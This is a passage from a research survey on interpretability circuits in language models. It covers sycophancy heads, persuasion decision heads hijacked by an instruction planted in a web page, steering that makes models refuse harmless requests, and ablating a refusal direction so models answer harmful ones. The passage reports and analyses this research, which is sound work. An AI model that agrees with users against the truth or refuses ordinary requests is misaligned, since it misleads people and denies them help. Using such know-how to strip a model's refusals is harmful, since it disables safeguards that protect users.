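When they patched the whole residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, R for the label-swapped run stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, while R for the deceptive run began to rise around layer 12. Between layers 12 and 17, the state at the last token seems to contain the user's opinion but no answer yet. Replacing it with the plain state removes the opinion from the deceptive run but has no effect on the label-swapped run, which has no opinion to remove. The logit lens misses this earlier stage because it can show only information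 already in the form of an answer.

Patching single heads gave a similar result. From layer 17 on, a head's effects in the two contrasts were strongly correlated (r = 0.85), which suggests that these heads retrieve answers whether or not there is an opinion. Among earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26. Some of these had a large effect in the deceptive run and almost none in the label-swapped one, and Chen and colleagues call them opinion heads. Restoring the plain values of four opinion heads reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because they kept only questions where the model gave way. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread across more heads, and restoring ten reduced sycophancy to 18.6% and 23.0% respectively.

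At least in this setting, sycophancy seems to misdirect the model rather than erase the correct answer from its internal state, as Joswin and colleagues describe it. The opinion heads don't strongly encode the correct answer in the plain run, so restoring their plain values can't simply put the answer back. The model must still have been able to find it once the opinion no longer interfered.

### Which opinions the heads respond to

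Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with other kinds of prompt and compared the early heads' effects with those in the original setting. These are the results for Llama:

| Change to the prompt | Correlation with the original effects | Top-10 heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia questions (TriviaQA), with no option letters | 0.85 | 8 |
| User objects after the model's first answer and proposes another | 0.73 | 8 |
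| User describes the wrong answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" and proposes nothing | 0.27 | 4 |

In the description test, the user might call hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". This opinion shares no content word with the option, so the heads can't be working by copying a repeated word. They also don't appear to carry the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues moved an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as an answer retrieval head's output did. The researchers infer that opinion heads carry something like a pointer to what the user said, which later layers look up.

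"Are you sure?" proposes no answer for the model to point to, and it works largely through other heads. Several of these encode the model's original, correct answer after the user's challenge, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress it. That is plausible, because patching these heads helps restore the correct answer, but finding an answer encoded in a head's output doesn't show that the head suppresses it. The evidence also comes from fewer models, since Gemma abandoned its correct answer after a bare challenge on only 12 usable questions. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, had found that influential heads attend unusually strongly to the user's expressions of doubt. A user who proposes an answer and one who only expresses doubt can produce the same error, so a circuit for one is a poor guide to the other.

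It is less clear that the opinion heads have much to do with pleasing users. Chen and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama, before the training that turns it into an assistant. The base model has no established notion of a user, so they inserted "The answer is (B)." into the text. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models, although the assistant's ten had more than twice as much effect in the assistant as in the base model. One explanation is that these heads pick up any answer stated earlier in the text, and that assistant training makes the model rely on them more. Attributing the same wrong answer to a textbook or an absent third person would help test this. Wang, Li and colleagues found that models agreed 13.6 points less on average when a prompt said "they believe" instead of "I believe", but did not trace that difference to particular heads.

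### Sycophancy or truthfulness?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares two prompts in which the user gives an opinion about a trivia question ("I believe the answer to ...") and asks "Am I correct?" The user is right in one prompt and wrong in the other. A separate contrast, which Pandey calls factual lying, compares true and false statements that the model has to judge. For each contrast, Pandey ranks the heads by how much their output differs between the two prompts.

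Across twelve models and a later version of one of them, between 40% and 87% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for factual lying. Path patching in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 showed that the connections between heads also had very similar effects in the two tasks. Pandey concludes that a sycophantic model detects the user's error with the same heads it uses for any false statement, but still agrees with the user.

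Chen and colleagues object that heads found by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. In both prompts of the sycophancy contrast, the user states a belief and hopes to hear that it is right, so the model's handling of those shared features cancels out. The prompts differ only in whether the claim is true, which is also the only difference in the lying contrast, so the overlap is roughly what anyone would expect.

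Two of Pandey's results fit this objection. Zeroing the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, whereas zeroing the opinion heads of Chen and colleagues lowers it. So the shared heads in this model reduce sycophancy, as heads that detect errors would. In Qwen3 8B, zeroing the shared heads lowered sycophancy, so their role may differ between models. The second result is that sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5% between versions 3.1 and 3.3 of Llama 70B, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey takes this to mean that training masked the sycophancy circuit without removing it. A simpler explanation is that the newer model can still distinguish true statements from false ones.

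Pandey's paper came out five months before the objection, but it contains some possible replies. The best is that zeroing the shared heads barely changed Gemma's accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. If the heads were simply the model's truth detector, accuracy should have dropped. But backup heads could explain why it didn't, and the same check on Qwen3 8B shows little because its accuracy was at chance level, 50%, both before and after.

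Another reply concerns matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, some of the same heads were important for agreement on such claims, but they wrote to the residual stream in a nearly perpendicular direction. Pandey argues that the heads therefore do more than carry a single truth signal. But zeroing them changed the models' agreement on taste only slightly, and in different directions in different models, so their contribution is unclear. Pandey also found that replacing the lying task with one that didn't involve judging correctness reduced the overlap in Gemma from 13 of 15 heads to 5. He takes this as evidence that the overlap isn't generic, but it supports the objection at least as well.

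These heads probably track mainly whether a claim is correct. That still supports half of Pandey's conclusion, since a model that agrees with a false claim may well represent that claim as false internally, but it doesn't show that the same heads produce the agreement. The amount of overlap also depends on the ranking method. In Llama 3.1 8B, 21 of the top 32 heads were shared when Pandey ranked them by the size of the difference in their output, but only 3 of the top 15 when he ranked them by patching. A more decisive experiment would vary separately whether the user states an opinion and whether the suggested answer is right, and compare the resulting heads in one model.

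### What the design leaves out

The label swap is a better control than any available for most disputed behaviours. It works because option letters are interchangeable and everyone agrees which option is correct, so the same output can be wrong in one prompt and right in another.

However, the design covers only one kind of sycophancy. Chen and colleagues study cases where a model trades a correct answer for a wrong one, and leave aside those where the user's pressure corrects a mistake. Other kinds include flattering feedback on a user's work, excessive praise, and agreement on matters of taste. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may agree with users for different reasons, one to seek approval and the other to avoid conflict.

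Exam questions are particularly unsuitable for studying excessive praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines excessive praise as the praise a reply contains minus the praise the situation warrants, with negative values counted as zero. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the user's contribution relative to what one would expect from that user. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, but in only 0.3% of replies to chemistry questions.

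Praise might still allow something like a label swap. "Great job" is reasonable for a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but excessive for an engineer, so a researcher could keep the sum and the reply fixed and vary the user. But somebody has to decide how much praise each user deserves, and people agree on this only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two experienced teachers scored 0.58 with each other and 0.45 on average with the researchers. Results about factual agreement can't be assumed to apply to praise either, because Vennemeyer and colleagues had earlier steered the two separately. The two also remained separate in a test with several turns of conversation and no explicit wrong answer from the user, where steering agreement made the model give in sooner but left praise unchanged.

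For matters of taste, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) uses consistency as a substitute for the right answer. Buchan told Llama 3 8B in some conversations that cats are better than dogs, and in others that dogs are better than cats, and asked each time whether it agreed. On seven topics, most of them matters of taste, it agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. Testing both sides also prevents a stable preference from being mistaken for sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, so it apparently did prefer books.

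The same model agreed with plainly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time. Anyone testing only such claims would have concluded that it was almost free of sycophancy. But the 93% depended heavily on a prompt that cast the model as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt the figure fell to 5%, because the model then declined to endorse either side. Buchan's method elicits a yes or no at a known position, so it could supply a metric for circuit discovery, but a circuit found this way might be involved in playing a friend as much as in sycophancy.

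### Does the effect belong to the behaviour or to the format?

Multiple-choice questions require the model to turn a preference into a letter, which ordinary conversation doesn't. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied models that switch to a wrong option after reading a persuasive passage. They traced the switch to a few "decision heads", above all head 24 in layer 17 of Llama 3. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, without weighing the evidence. Earlier heads that respond to keywords in the passage redirect the decision heads' attention. The same mechanism appeared when the model had to choose the best of four web pages and one of them contained an instruction to favour it. Heads like these seem to serve the choice among listed options, whatever caused it, so a circuit for multiple-choice sycophancy will include them unless the researcher uses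 a control such as the label swap.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* that answer letters can be misleading, although their experiments concern steering rather than circuits. They computed directions meant to move a model's judgement of social behaviour from "taboo" towards "expected", using questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same directions. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering still favoured the original letters, with an effect of 3.00 compared with 4.63 before the change. Its effect on the intended meaning was slightly negative, at −0.33. The effect on the letters was larger than the effect on the meaning in all five reassignments.

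However, one of the four models, Qwen 2.5, followed the meaning more than the letters, and so did the models taken together on another dataset of moral judgements. For sycophancy, the format even reversed the result. Gao and colleagues tested published directions meant to make two Llama 2 models more sycophantic. On multiple-choice questions, the directions lowered the score by 0.48, which suggests that they had failed, but in open-ended replies they raised judges' ratings of sycophancy by 1.11. The scales differ, so only the signs of these changes are comparable.

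*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it, without changing the wording, raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points.

In the Llama 3.1 8B circuit, whether a head belongs to the behaviour or to the task of answering probably depends on its depth. The heads from layer 17 on serve the task of answering, since they matter just as much when the user has no opinion. The opinion heads are more likely to belong to the behaviour, because most of them still matter when the letters are removed and when the user only describes an answer. But the free-form test on TriviaQA still measures the model's preference at the first token of a short answer, so it doesn't show whether the same heads are involved when a model gives way gradually, over several paragraphs,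 without stating a wrong fact.

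## Studies that trace whole free-form responses

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that explains time in verse ("River without end, time flows silent through ...") or in prose ("Time is the unstoppable flow of events ..."). No single word makes the first answer verse, so a metric read from the opening word, such as the logit of "River" minus the logit of "Time", would miss the line breaks and rhythm that come later.

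Most circuit research still measures only one output token. *Query Circuits* (2025) explains that each token of a long answer takes another pass through the model, and nobody had fully worked out how to divide credit among components across many passes. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) still scored only the first token of multi-token answers.

### Why a judge's score can't simply replace the logit

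The obvious alternative is to patch a component, let the model write a whole reply, and have a person or a language model (a "judge model") score it. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same team, argues that this scoring is costly and gives only coarse feedback. In a model with 1,000 attention heads, patching each head on 50 prompts would produce 50,000 replies to judge. Most of those judgments would probably be wasted, because patching one head seldom changes a reply enough to move its score from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale.

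Gradient methods such as EAP-IG would avoid the separate runs, but they can't use the score of a single finished reply. The average score over many sampled replies does have a gradient, because a small change to an internal value h smoothly changes how probable each reply is. If J is the score of a reply τ and π its probability, then

$$\nabla_h\, \mathbb{E}[J(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\left[J(\tau)\, \nabla_h \log \pi(\tau)\right]$$

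*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses this idea to trace reasoning. Its method, Integrated Policy Gradient, tracks how the expected score changes as an internal value moves from a baseline to its actual level, much as EAP-IG does with a logit difference. The score can be as simple as whether the final answer was correct. *Bergson* (2026) recommends judge-scored replies for tracing a subjective behaviour back to training examples, and *Matryoshka attribution* uses scored replies to trace a change in behaviour to a model's weights. A gradient method can therefore use a judge's score, but the researcher still has to sample and judge many replies, and with few samples the estimate will be noisy.

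### Generative Causal Mediation

Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), a method from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, avoids judging responses during the search. It starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as an instruction to respond in prose or in verse. The model answers both prompts, and a judge model confirms that only one answer has the property being studied. The search then uses these two long answers as fixed points of comparison.

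Call the prose prompt p and its answer r, and the verse prompt p′ and its answer r′. The researchers run the model on the prose prompt but replace one head's output, z, with its value from the verse prompt, z′. They don't let the model write anything. They compute how probable it now finds each stored answer:

$$\text{score} = \log \pi(r' \mid p,\ z \leftarrow z') - \log \pi(r \mid p,\ z \leftarrow z')$$

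The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every word contributes. A high score means the patched head makes the verse answer more likely relative to the prose one. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched model's preference, which is the same for every head and so doesn't affect the ranking. The researchers average the scores over 50 pairs and keep the top few per cent of heads.

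The score has a gradient, so a faster variant can estimate it for all heads at once, as EAP does for edges. A third variant sets each head's output to zero and needs no verse prompt during patching.

GCM doesn't trace edges, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness or necessity, so the result is a list of influential heads, not yet a circuit. They tested the list by steering, which meant changing the chosen heads' outputs, and had Llama 3.1 70B judge the model's new answers. An answer counted as a success only if it got top marks for the property, fluency and relevance. The judge's accept-or-reject decisions matched a single human annotator's in 82 to 95% of cases.

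The team tried to make Qwen1.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B refuse harmless requests, criticise a haiku the user loved, and answer in verse. For comparison, they also picked heads at random and with linear probes, simple classifiers that rank each head by how well its activity distinguishes the two kinds of answer. The table shows the average success rate over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. The first three rows are for SOLAR, steered by adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

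| Task | Patching | Fast estimate | Zeroing | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 24% | 23% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| Sycophancy | 79% | 78% | 70% | 71% | 60% |
| Verse | 46% | 46% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| All models, tasks and steering methods | 40% | 40% | 26% | 34% | 27% |

These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in every case except refusal in SOLAR. But the researchers chose those settings on the same 50 prompts they used to find the heads. On new datasets, the success rate was 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse and 10–30% for sycophancy.

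The best evidence that the ranking finds something specific comes from verse, where the heads found by patching in SOLAR did more than three times as well as random ones. For sycophancy on the original prompts, steering a random 3% of heads could achieve 100% success, so success there is very weak evidence of which heads matter.

A deeper problem is that the sycophancy contrast may compare two sycophantic replies. One prompt says "I love this haiku", the other says "I hate this haiku", and both ask for a critique. GCM treats the harsh reply to the second prompt as the alternative to sycophancy, but the model wrote that reply for a user who hated the poem. Patching a head from one run into the other therefore tests whether the head carries the user's opinion, which is also how Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe the cause in this task. The judge assessed only whether the new reply pointed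 out more flaws than the old one, so a model that found fault with every poem would pass.

Steering all the heads worked about as well as steering the selected ones on some models and tasks, though it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. Steering small sets of selected heads tended to lower the models' scores on MMLU exam questions the most. Those heads may serve other purposes too, or the strong steering that small sets require may cause the drop. Either way, successful steering doesn't show that a property is located in the steered heads.

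### Patching along a fixed response

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked for circuit edges to explain how adding or subtracting a refusal direction changes what a model writes. Unusually, their clean and corrupted runs process exactly the same text. They steer the model from one layer onwards in the clean run and don't steer it in the corrupted run.

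They first generated the model's answer to each prompt with and without steering, and kept the cases where steering changed whether the model refused. They then used teacher forcing, feeding one of the stored answers back to the model token by token, regardless of which tokens it would have generated itself. The steered and unsteered runs therefore have the same preceding text at every position, but their top next tokens can differ. The metric at each position is the logit of the steered run's top token minus the logit of the unsteered run's top token. After the word "I", for example, the top token might be "cannot" in one run and "would" in the other.

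At most positions both runs favour the same token, so the metric is zero and gives no information about steering. Cheng and colleagues masked these positions, which left 40,473 of 153,896 (26%) for Gemma 2 2B. For the remaining positions, they computed EAP-IG scores, taking the slope at ten steps between no steering and full steering, and averaged each edge's scores over all positions and responses. They used both steered and unsteered answers as the stored text. A transformer predicts at every position at once, so they could process a whole answer without starting again for each token.

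The resulting circuits reached the usual 85% faithfulness with roughly a tenth of the edges:

| Model | Edges in circuit | Edges considered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8% |

Cheng and colleagues tried random circuits of twice the size in only two models, Gemma and Llama, and faithfulness stayed below 10% in both. When only the edges outside the circuit carried the steering, faithfulness was close to zero, so necessity was close to 100%. They take this as evidence of completeness, but only of the weaker kind, which doesn't rule out backups within the circuit.

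The edges considered all lie at or after the layer where steering begins. The circuit therefore shows how an added direction produces or prevents a refusal, but not how the model recognises a harmful request. Explaining that would require a separate circuit leading up to the direction.

To test whether the circuit depends on how they obtained the direction, the researchers compared three methods in Gemma and Llama. The resulting directions were only modestly similar, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means identical. Yet about 90% or more of the edges in the smaller of any two circuits also appeared in the larger, and a circuit found with one direction was largely faithful for the others. This is a good sign that the circuit doesn't depend much on the method, but the comparisons weren't independent. All three directions acted at the same layer, and the training text for two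 of them included answers that the team had produced by steering with the third.

Cheng and colleagues also tested one result on newly generated text. Hardly any of the strongest edges led to the parts of attention heads that determine where they attend. Most led to MLPs, to the final output, or to the parts of heads that determine what information to copy. When the models wrote freely with every head's attention pattern held at its unsteered value, steering lost only 8.8% of its effect on average. It lost 64% when the copied information was held at its unsteered value instead. Scores computed on stored answers had therefore correctly predicted which kind of connection matters when the models write freely, though this doesn't confirm the particular 900 or 13,500 edges.

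Refusal is also an easy case for a study of long responses, because it usually shows in the first few words. Cheng and colleagues found that directions trained on the first 64 tokens worked better than directions trained on whole answers. Averaging over positions can obscure this early signal. In Llama, refusals were so short that about 90% of the response positions listed for the analysis came from answers that complied, so the edge scores may largely reflect word choices well into long, compliant answers. The metric uses only each run's most likely token, but the team also tested a version that compared the full range of predictions, and it gave circuits of similar faithfulness.

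### Rewriting a sentence with the opposite sentiment

In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) studied how models reverse the sentiment of a text while changing as little as possible. They started with a single word and then moved to whole sentences. A typical prompt is "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", and the metric is the logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good", averaged over 200 pairs of adjectives.

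They found two competing mechanisms in GPT-2. Head 5 in layer 7 carries the label "Negative" to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in layers 8 and 9 help turn it into a negative word. Two heads in layer 10 copy "good" from the first sentence, which works against the change. Components in Pythia 410M and Llama 3.2 1B had similar roles, but these models relied more on attention and less on MLPs to produce the new word.

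The team then had GPT-2 rewrite entire sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, while they amplified the layer 7 head's response to the label. The share of rewrites that changed a classifier's prediction rose from under 50% to over 90%. The number of edits changed by less than 10%, so the model wasn't simply writing new sentences. Amplifying the corresponding head in Pythia gave similar results.

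So an attention head found with a one-token metric can control a property of a whole sentence. But sentiment is a favourable case because one adjective often decides it, and the sentence test covered only one head, not the full circuit.

Even for sentiment, the mechanism depends on the wording. Nguyen and colleagues also used prompts ending in "This movie is not", where the right continuation is "good". On these prompts, the heads that copy the original adjective helped produce "good", and the heads that had promoted "bad" mostly worked against it. A model writing freely can write either "bad" or "not good". Researchers who stored only one of these rewrites and measured its likelihood would find the heads that promote that phrasing, and might conclude that the others oppose negative sentiment.

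### What the likelihood of a stored response measures

The same problem affects GCM, which scores each head by its effect on the probability of particular stored answers. The chance that a model answers in verse is the sum of the probabilities of all possible verse answers, each of which contributes very little. A head that makes the model rhyme could make verse far more common while making the unrhymed "River without end" less likely, and GCM would give it a low score. GCM could also give a high score to a head that makes images of water more likely but has no such effect on verse.

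Using 50 pairs helps with quirks like this, because few of the stored poems will be about rivers, but it doesn't help with anything the stored answers share, such as old-fashioned vocabulary or length.

Answer length affects GCM's scores because the formula adds up log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens. Suppose the verse answer has 40 tokens and the prose answer 100, and patching a head slightly disrupts the model, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01. The verse answer loses 0.4 and the prose answer loses 1.0, so the head's score rises by 0.6, although the head has nothing to do with verse. A head that does promote verse, by raising the log-probability of five line breaks by 0.1 each, gains only 0.5. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues generated answers of about 128 tokens, which limits the problem when both answers run to full length. Dividing by length would remove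 this error.

Topic is harder to control. One of the refusal pairs contains two requests for planting instructions, one for a flower and one for a bomb. Changing that one word changes almost everything in the response, from a page of gardening advice to a refusal. If the stored refusal mentions explosives, any head that passes on the word "bomb" will make that refusal more likely. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by using the same text in both runs, but their metric still treats a choice between two synonyms the same as a choice between agreeing and refusing.

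*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a study of training data, suggests a tighter control. It compares a written sentence containing the target word with the same sentence containing a neutral word instead, so that the fluency of the rest cancels out. It also requires its methods to beat a baseline based only on fluency. For tone, researchers could write a courteous and a curt version of the same reply, matched in content and length, but the model would then be scoring two texts that it would probably never have written.

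There is evidence that models respond differently to text they didn't write. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that when the start of a reply departs from what a model trained as an assistant was about to write, the model's next predictions become less certain, and it can report, if asked, that the words were inserted. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences the model had generated itself affected its behaviour more than handwritten sentences with the same meaning, which had almost no effect. That experiment tested reasoning, not the scoring of finished replies, but it shows that two texts with the same meaning can affect a model differently.

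Both GCM and Cheng and colleagues use answers the model wrote itself, which is better than using handwritten text. But each answer fits only the condition that produced it. GCM measures the likelihood of the verse answer after a prompt that asked for prose, and Cheng and colleagues run the unsteered model on text the steered model wrote. Some of the components they found may only be responding to this mismatch. The stored text can also cause part of the effect that the researchers want to attribute to a component. After reading "River without end, time flows silent", a model is likely to continue in verse whichever head has been patched, so the later tokens provide little evidence about what makes it start writing verse.

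*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) gives a formal limit on how far results from fixed responses can differ from results on a model's own writing:

$$|R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{fixed}}| \le 2L_{\max}\,\text{TV}(P, Q)$$

Here R is the average loss, which measures how bad the responses are, and L_max is the largest possible loss. TV is the total variation distance between the model's distribution of responses, P, and the fixed one, Q. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If Q is a single stored response, TV equals 1 minus the probability that the model writes exactly that response. For a response of 128 tokens, each with a probability of one half, that probability is about 3 in 10³⁹. The distance is then practically 1, so the limit rules nothing out.

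The likelihoods may still be useful, but their connection with the property has to be tested on new text. GCM passes such a test in part, since steering the heads it ranked highest succeeded 40% of the time on average, against 27% for random heads. The 85% faithfulness in Cheng and colleagues' study has no equivalent check. It was measured on stored answers, so it doesn't show how often the models would refuse if they wrote freely with only the circuit carrying the steering. Refusals would be fairly easy to count, but somebody would have to rate the models' writing for tone or evasiveness.

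## Studies that trace an internal direction instead of an output

Before searching for a circuit, researchers can use ratings to sort examples into those that show a property and those that don't. They can then compute a trait direction from the two groups and trace a circuit to the model's position along that direction. This position is a single number at every token, so nobody has to pick a telltale word or rate new replies during the search.

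### Building a trait direction

Researchers often call the directions for personality traits "persona vectors". As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues explain in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the usual method starts with two contrasting prompts, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both. For the trait "evil", one question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and researchers keep only the answers that pass on both. They then average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of these answers. If h̄⁺ is the average for answers with the trait and h̄⁻ the average for the opposite answers, the direction v and its value z for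 any internal state h are

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}, \qquad z = \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Tracing uses z as the metric and leaves the model unchanged, whereas steering adds a multiple of v to the residual stream. EAP-IG can use z because it has a gradient, as a logit difference does. The circuit then ends at the chosen layer instead of at the logits.

Researchers studying refusal usually average over prompts instead of answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracted models' average internal state on harmless requests from their average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction made models refuse harmless requests. In one example, the model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

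The method is easy to repeat for other traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 of them. But it works only if the model produces examples of the trait. When Zeng, Emami and Choi tried 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, which left nothing to average. They had to take a direction from a fine-tuned version of the model instead.

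The examples used to build a trait direction also define the trait, and a reader can easily overlook that definition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked which kinds of sycophancy appeared in the answers used to build their sycophancy vector. Few of the answers validated the user's emotions, partly because the questions seldom prompted such replies. A circuit traced to this vector would therefore reveal little about emotional validation, even though many people would consider such validation sycophantic. Mislabelled examples can also distort the direction.

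### Recognising a property without expressing it

Suppose a moderation report quotes a toxic message, and the model continues it with a harmless word such as "removed". A circuit traced to that word explains why the model produced it, but may leave out the parts that detected the toxicity. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) therefore traced circuits to internal directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, using a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution.

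Each direction comes from 5,000 examples with the property and 5,000 without it. The toxicity examples are toxic sentences and cleaned-up versions of the same sentences. The truthfulness examples are true and false statements, and the reasoning examples are questions that need several steps and questions that need only recall. The concept score is the value along the direction at the last token.

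The nodes in these circuits are features instead of attention heads and MLPs. A separately trained network, called a cross-layer transcoder, approximates the MLPs' output as a sum of a few active features from a large set. Many features respond to something people can recognise, such as swear words.

For 50 prompts per concept, Palit and colleagues traced one circuit to the concept score and another to the model's next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the concept circuit, only in the token circuit, or in both. Each cell in the table gives the change in Gemma 2 2B's concept score, followed by the share of prompts on which its next token changed.

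| Concept | Score before | Concept-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2, 0% | −0.7, 100% | −66.0, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4, 0% | +0.4, 100% | −27.7, 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1, 0% | +0.5, 92% | +10.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0, 25% | 0.0, 100% | −38.9, 67% |

For toxicity and sentiment, the model can lose much of its concept score and still produce the same next token. Truthfulness is the main exception. Removing the concept-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93% and changed the token on two thirds. The model seems to use largely the same features to register whether a statement is true and to choose the next word. This is plausible because the knowledge needed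 to recognise "The capital of Japan is Osaka" as false also helps a model complete "The capital of Japan is". Deception may behave similarly, since it depends on what the model takes to be true.

The reasoning result is hard to interpret because the score was negative on every test prompt. Palit and colleagues conclude that the direction was registering an absence of reasoning, so removing features raised the score towards zero.

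In Llama 3.2 1B, removing token-only features always changed the next token, while removing concept-only features never did. But two of the four directions were poor. The truthfulness direction classified statements with 55.2% accuracy, barely above chance, and removing its 11 or so concept-only features had no measurable effect. For sentiment, removing the concept-only features moved the score from −0.47 to +2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, but the score changed sign and ended up about five times as far from zero.

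Part of the separation follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. Token-only features are, by definition, those that the tracing method identified as unimportant for the concept score, so if removing them doesn't change the score, that mainly confirms that the method traces accurately. Removing the shared features is more informative. For toxicity, it lowered the score slightly more than removing the concept-only features did, so the two circuits overlap substantially. Palit and colleagues also didn't compare these removals with removing random sets of features of equal size.

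The next token is also a poor measure of expression. These experiments show that a model can register toxicity in a text without letting it affect the next word. They don't show whether the same features would be active if the model wrote something toxic itself. Testing that would require tracing the model's own toxic replies.

Studies of directions also suggest that recognising a property differs from acting on it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) built separate directions in GPT-OSS for the harmfulness of a request and for the model's refusal, and found them nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared detection with steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The direction that best detected a property differed from the one that best steered it in 59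 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between average activations than with directions adjusted for how the activations vary together.

Palit and colleagues traced their circuits to the simple difference of averages but calculated accuracy with an adjusted direction. The 90.0% accuracy they report for toxicity in Gemma is therefore for the adjusted direction, not the one whose circuit they traced.

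Their method is useful in practice because it can reveal when a direction tracks the wrong thing, which high classification accuracy can hide. The toxicity score depended heavily on two first-layer features, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared on 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a film review. For truthfulness, one of the strongest features responded to place names, apparently because many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country.

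### The circuits before and after a refusal direction

Palit and colleagues traced how a direction gets its value, but not how that value affects what the model writes. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied both in Qwen2.5 7B by splitting the model at the layer where the direction lies. They call the earlier edges that build the direction's value the reconstruction circuit, and the later edges that carry the effect of steering to the model's output the transmission circuit.

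The refusal experiment used a direction at layer 15, built from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. On 64 new harmful prompts, the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, averaged 4.94. Positive log-odds mean that the model is more likely to refuse than not. Removing the direction at layer 15 lowered the average to −4.06, so the direction clearly affects refusal.

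To find the reconstruction circuit, they compared an ordinary run on a harmful prompt with a run with the direction removed at every layer. A connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges rebuilt the direction's value with 98.8% faithfulness and 93.9% necessity.

This circuit is small, but both runs contain the same harmful request. A component that recognises the harm and represents it in some other direction may have nearly the same output in both runs, so patching would assign it little importance. The 699 edges therefore show how the model rebuilds the value after it is removed, but they may not include every component that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one.

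Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested behaviour with a different set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The model normally refused 93.8% of the harmful requests, and 6.3% after they removed the direction. It refused 95.3% when only the 3,000 edges kept their normal values, and 20.3% when they ablated just those edges.

Ablating the 3,000 edges also lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.94 to −9.73, while ablating random sets of equal size left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70. With the 3,000 edges still ablated, the researchers then restored the direction's normal value at layer 15 at every token of the prompt. This raised the log-odds to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the loss. So almost all of these edges' effect on refusal passes through the direction's value at layer 15, which is a single number at each token.

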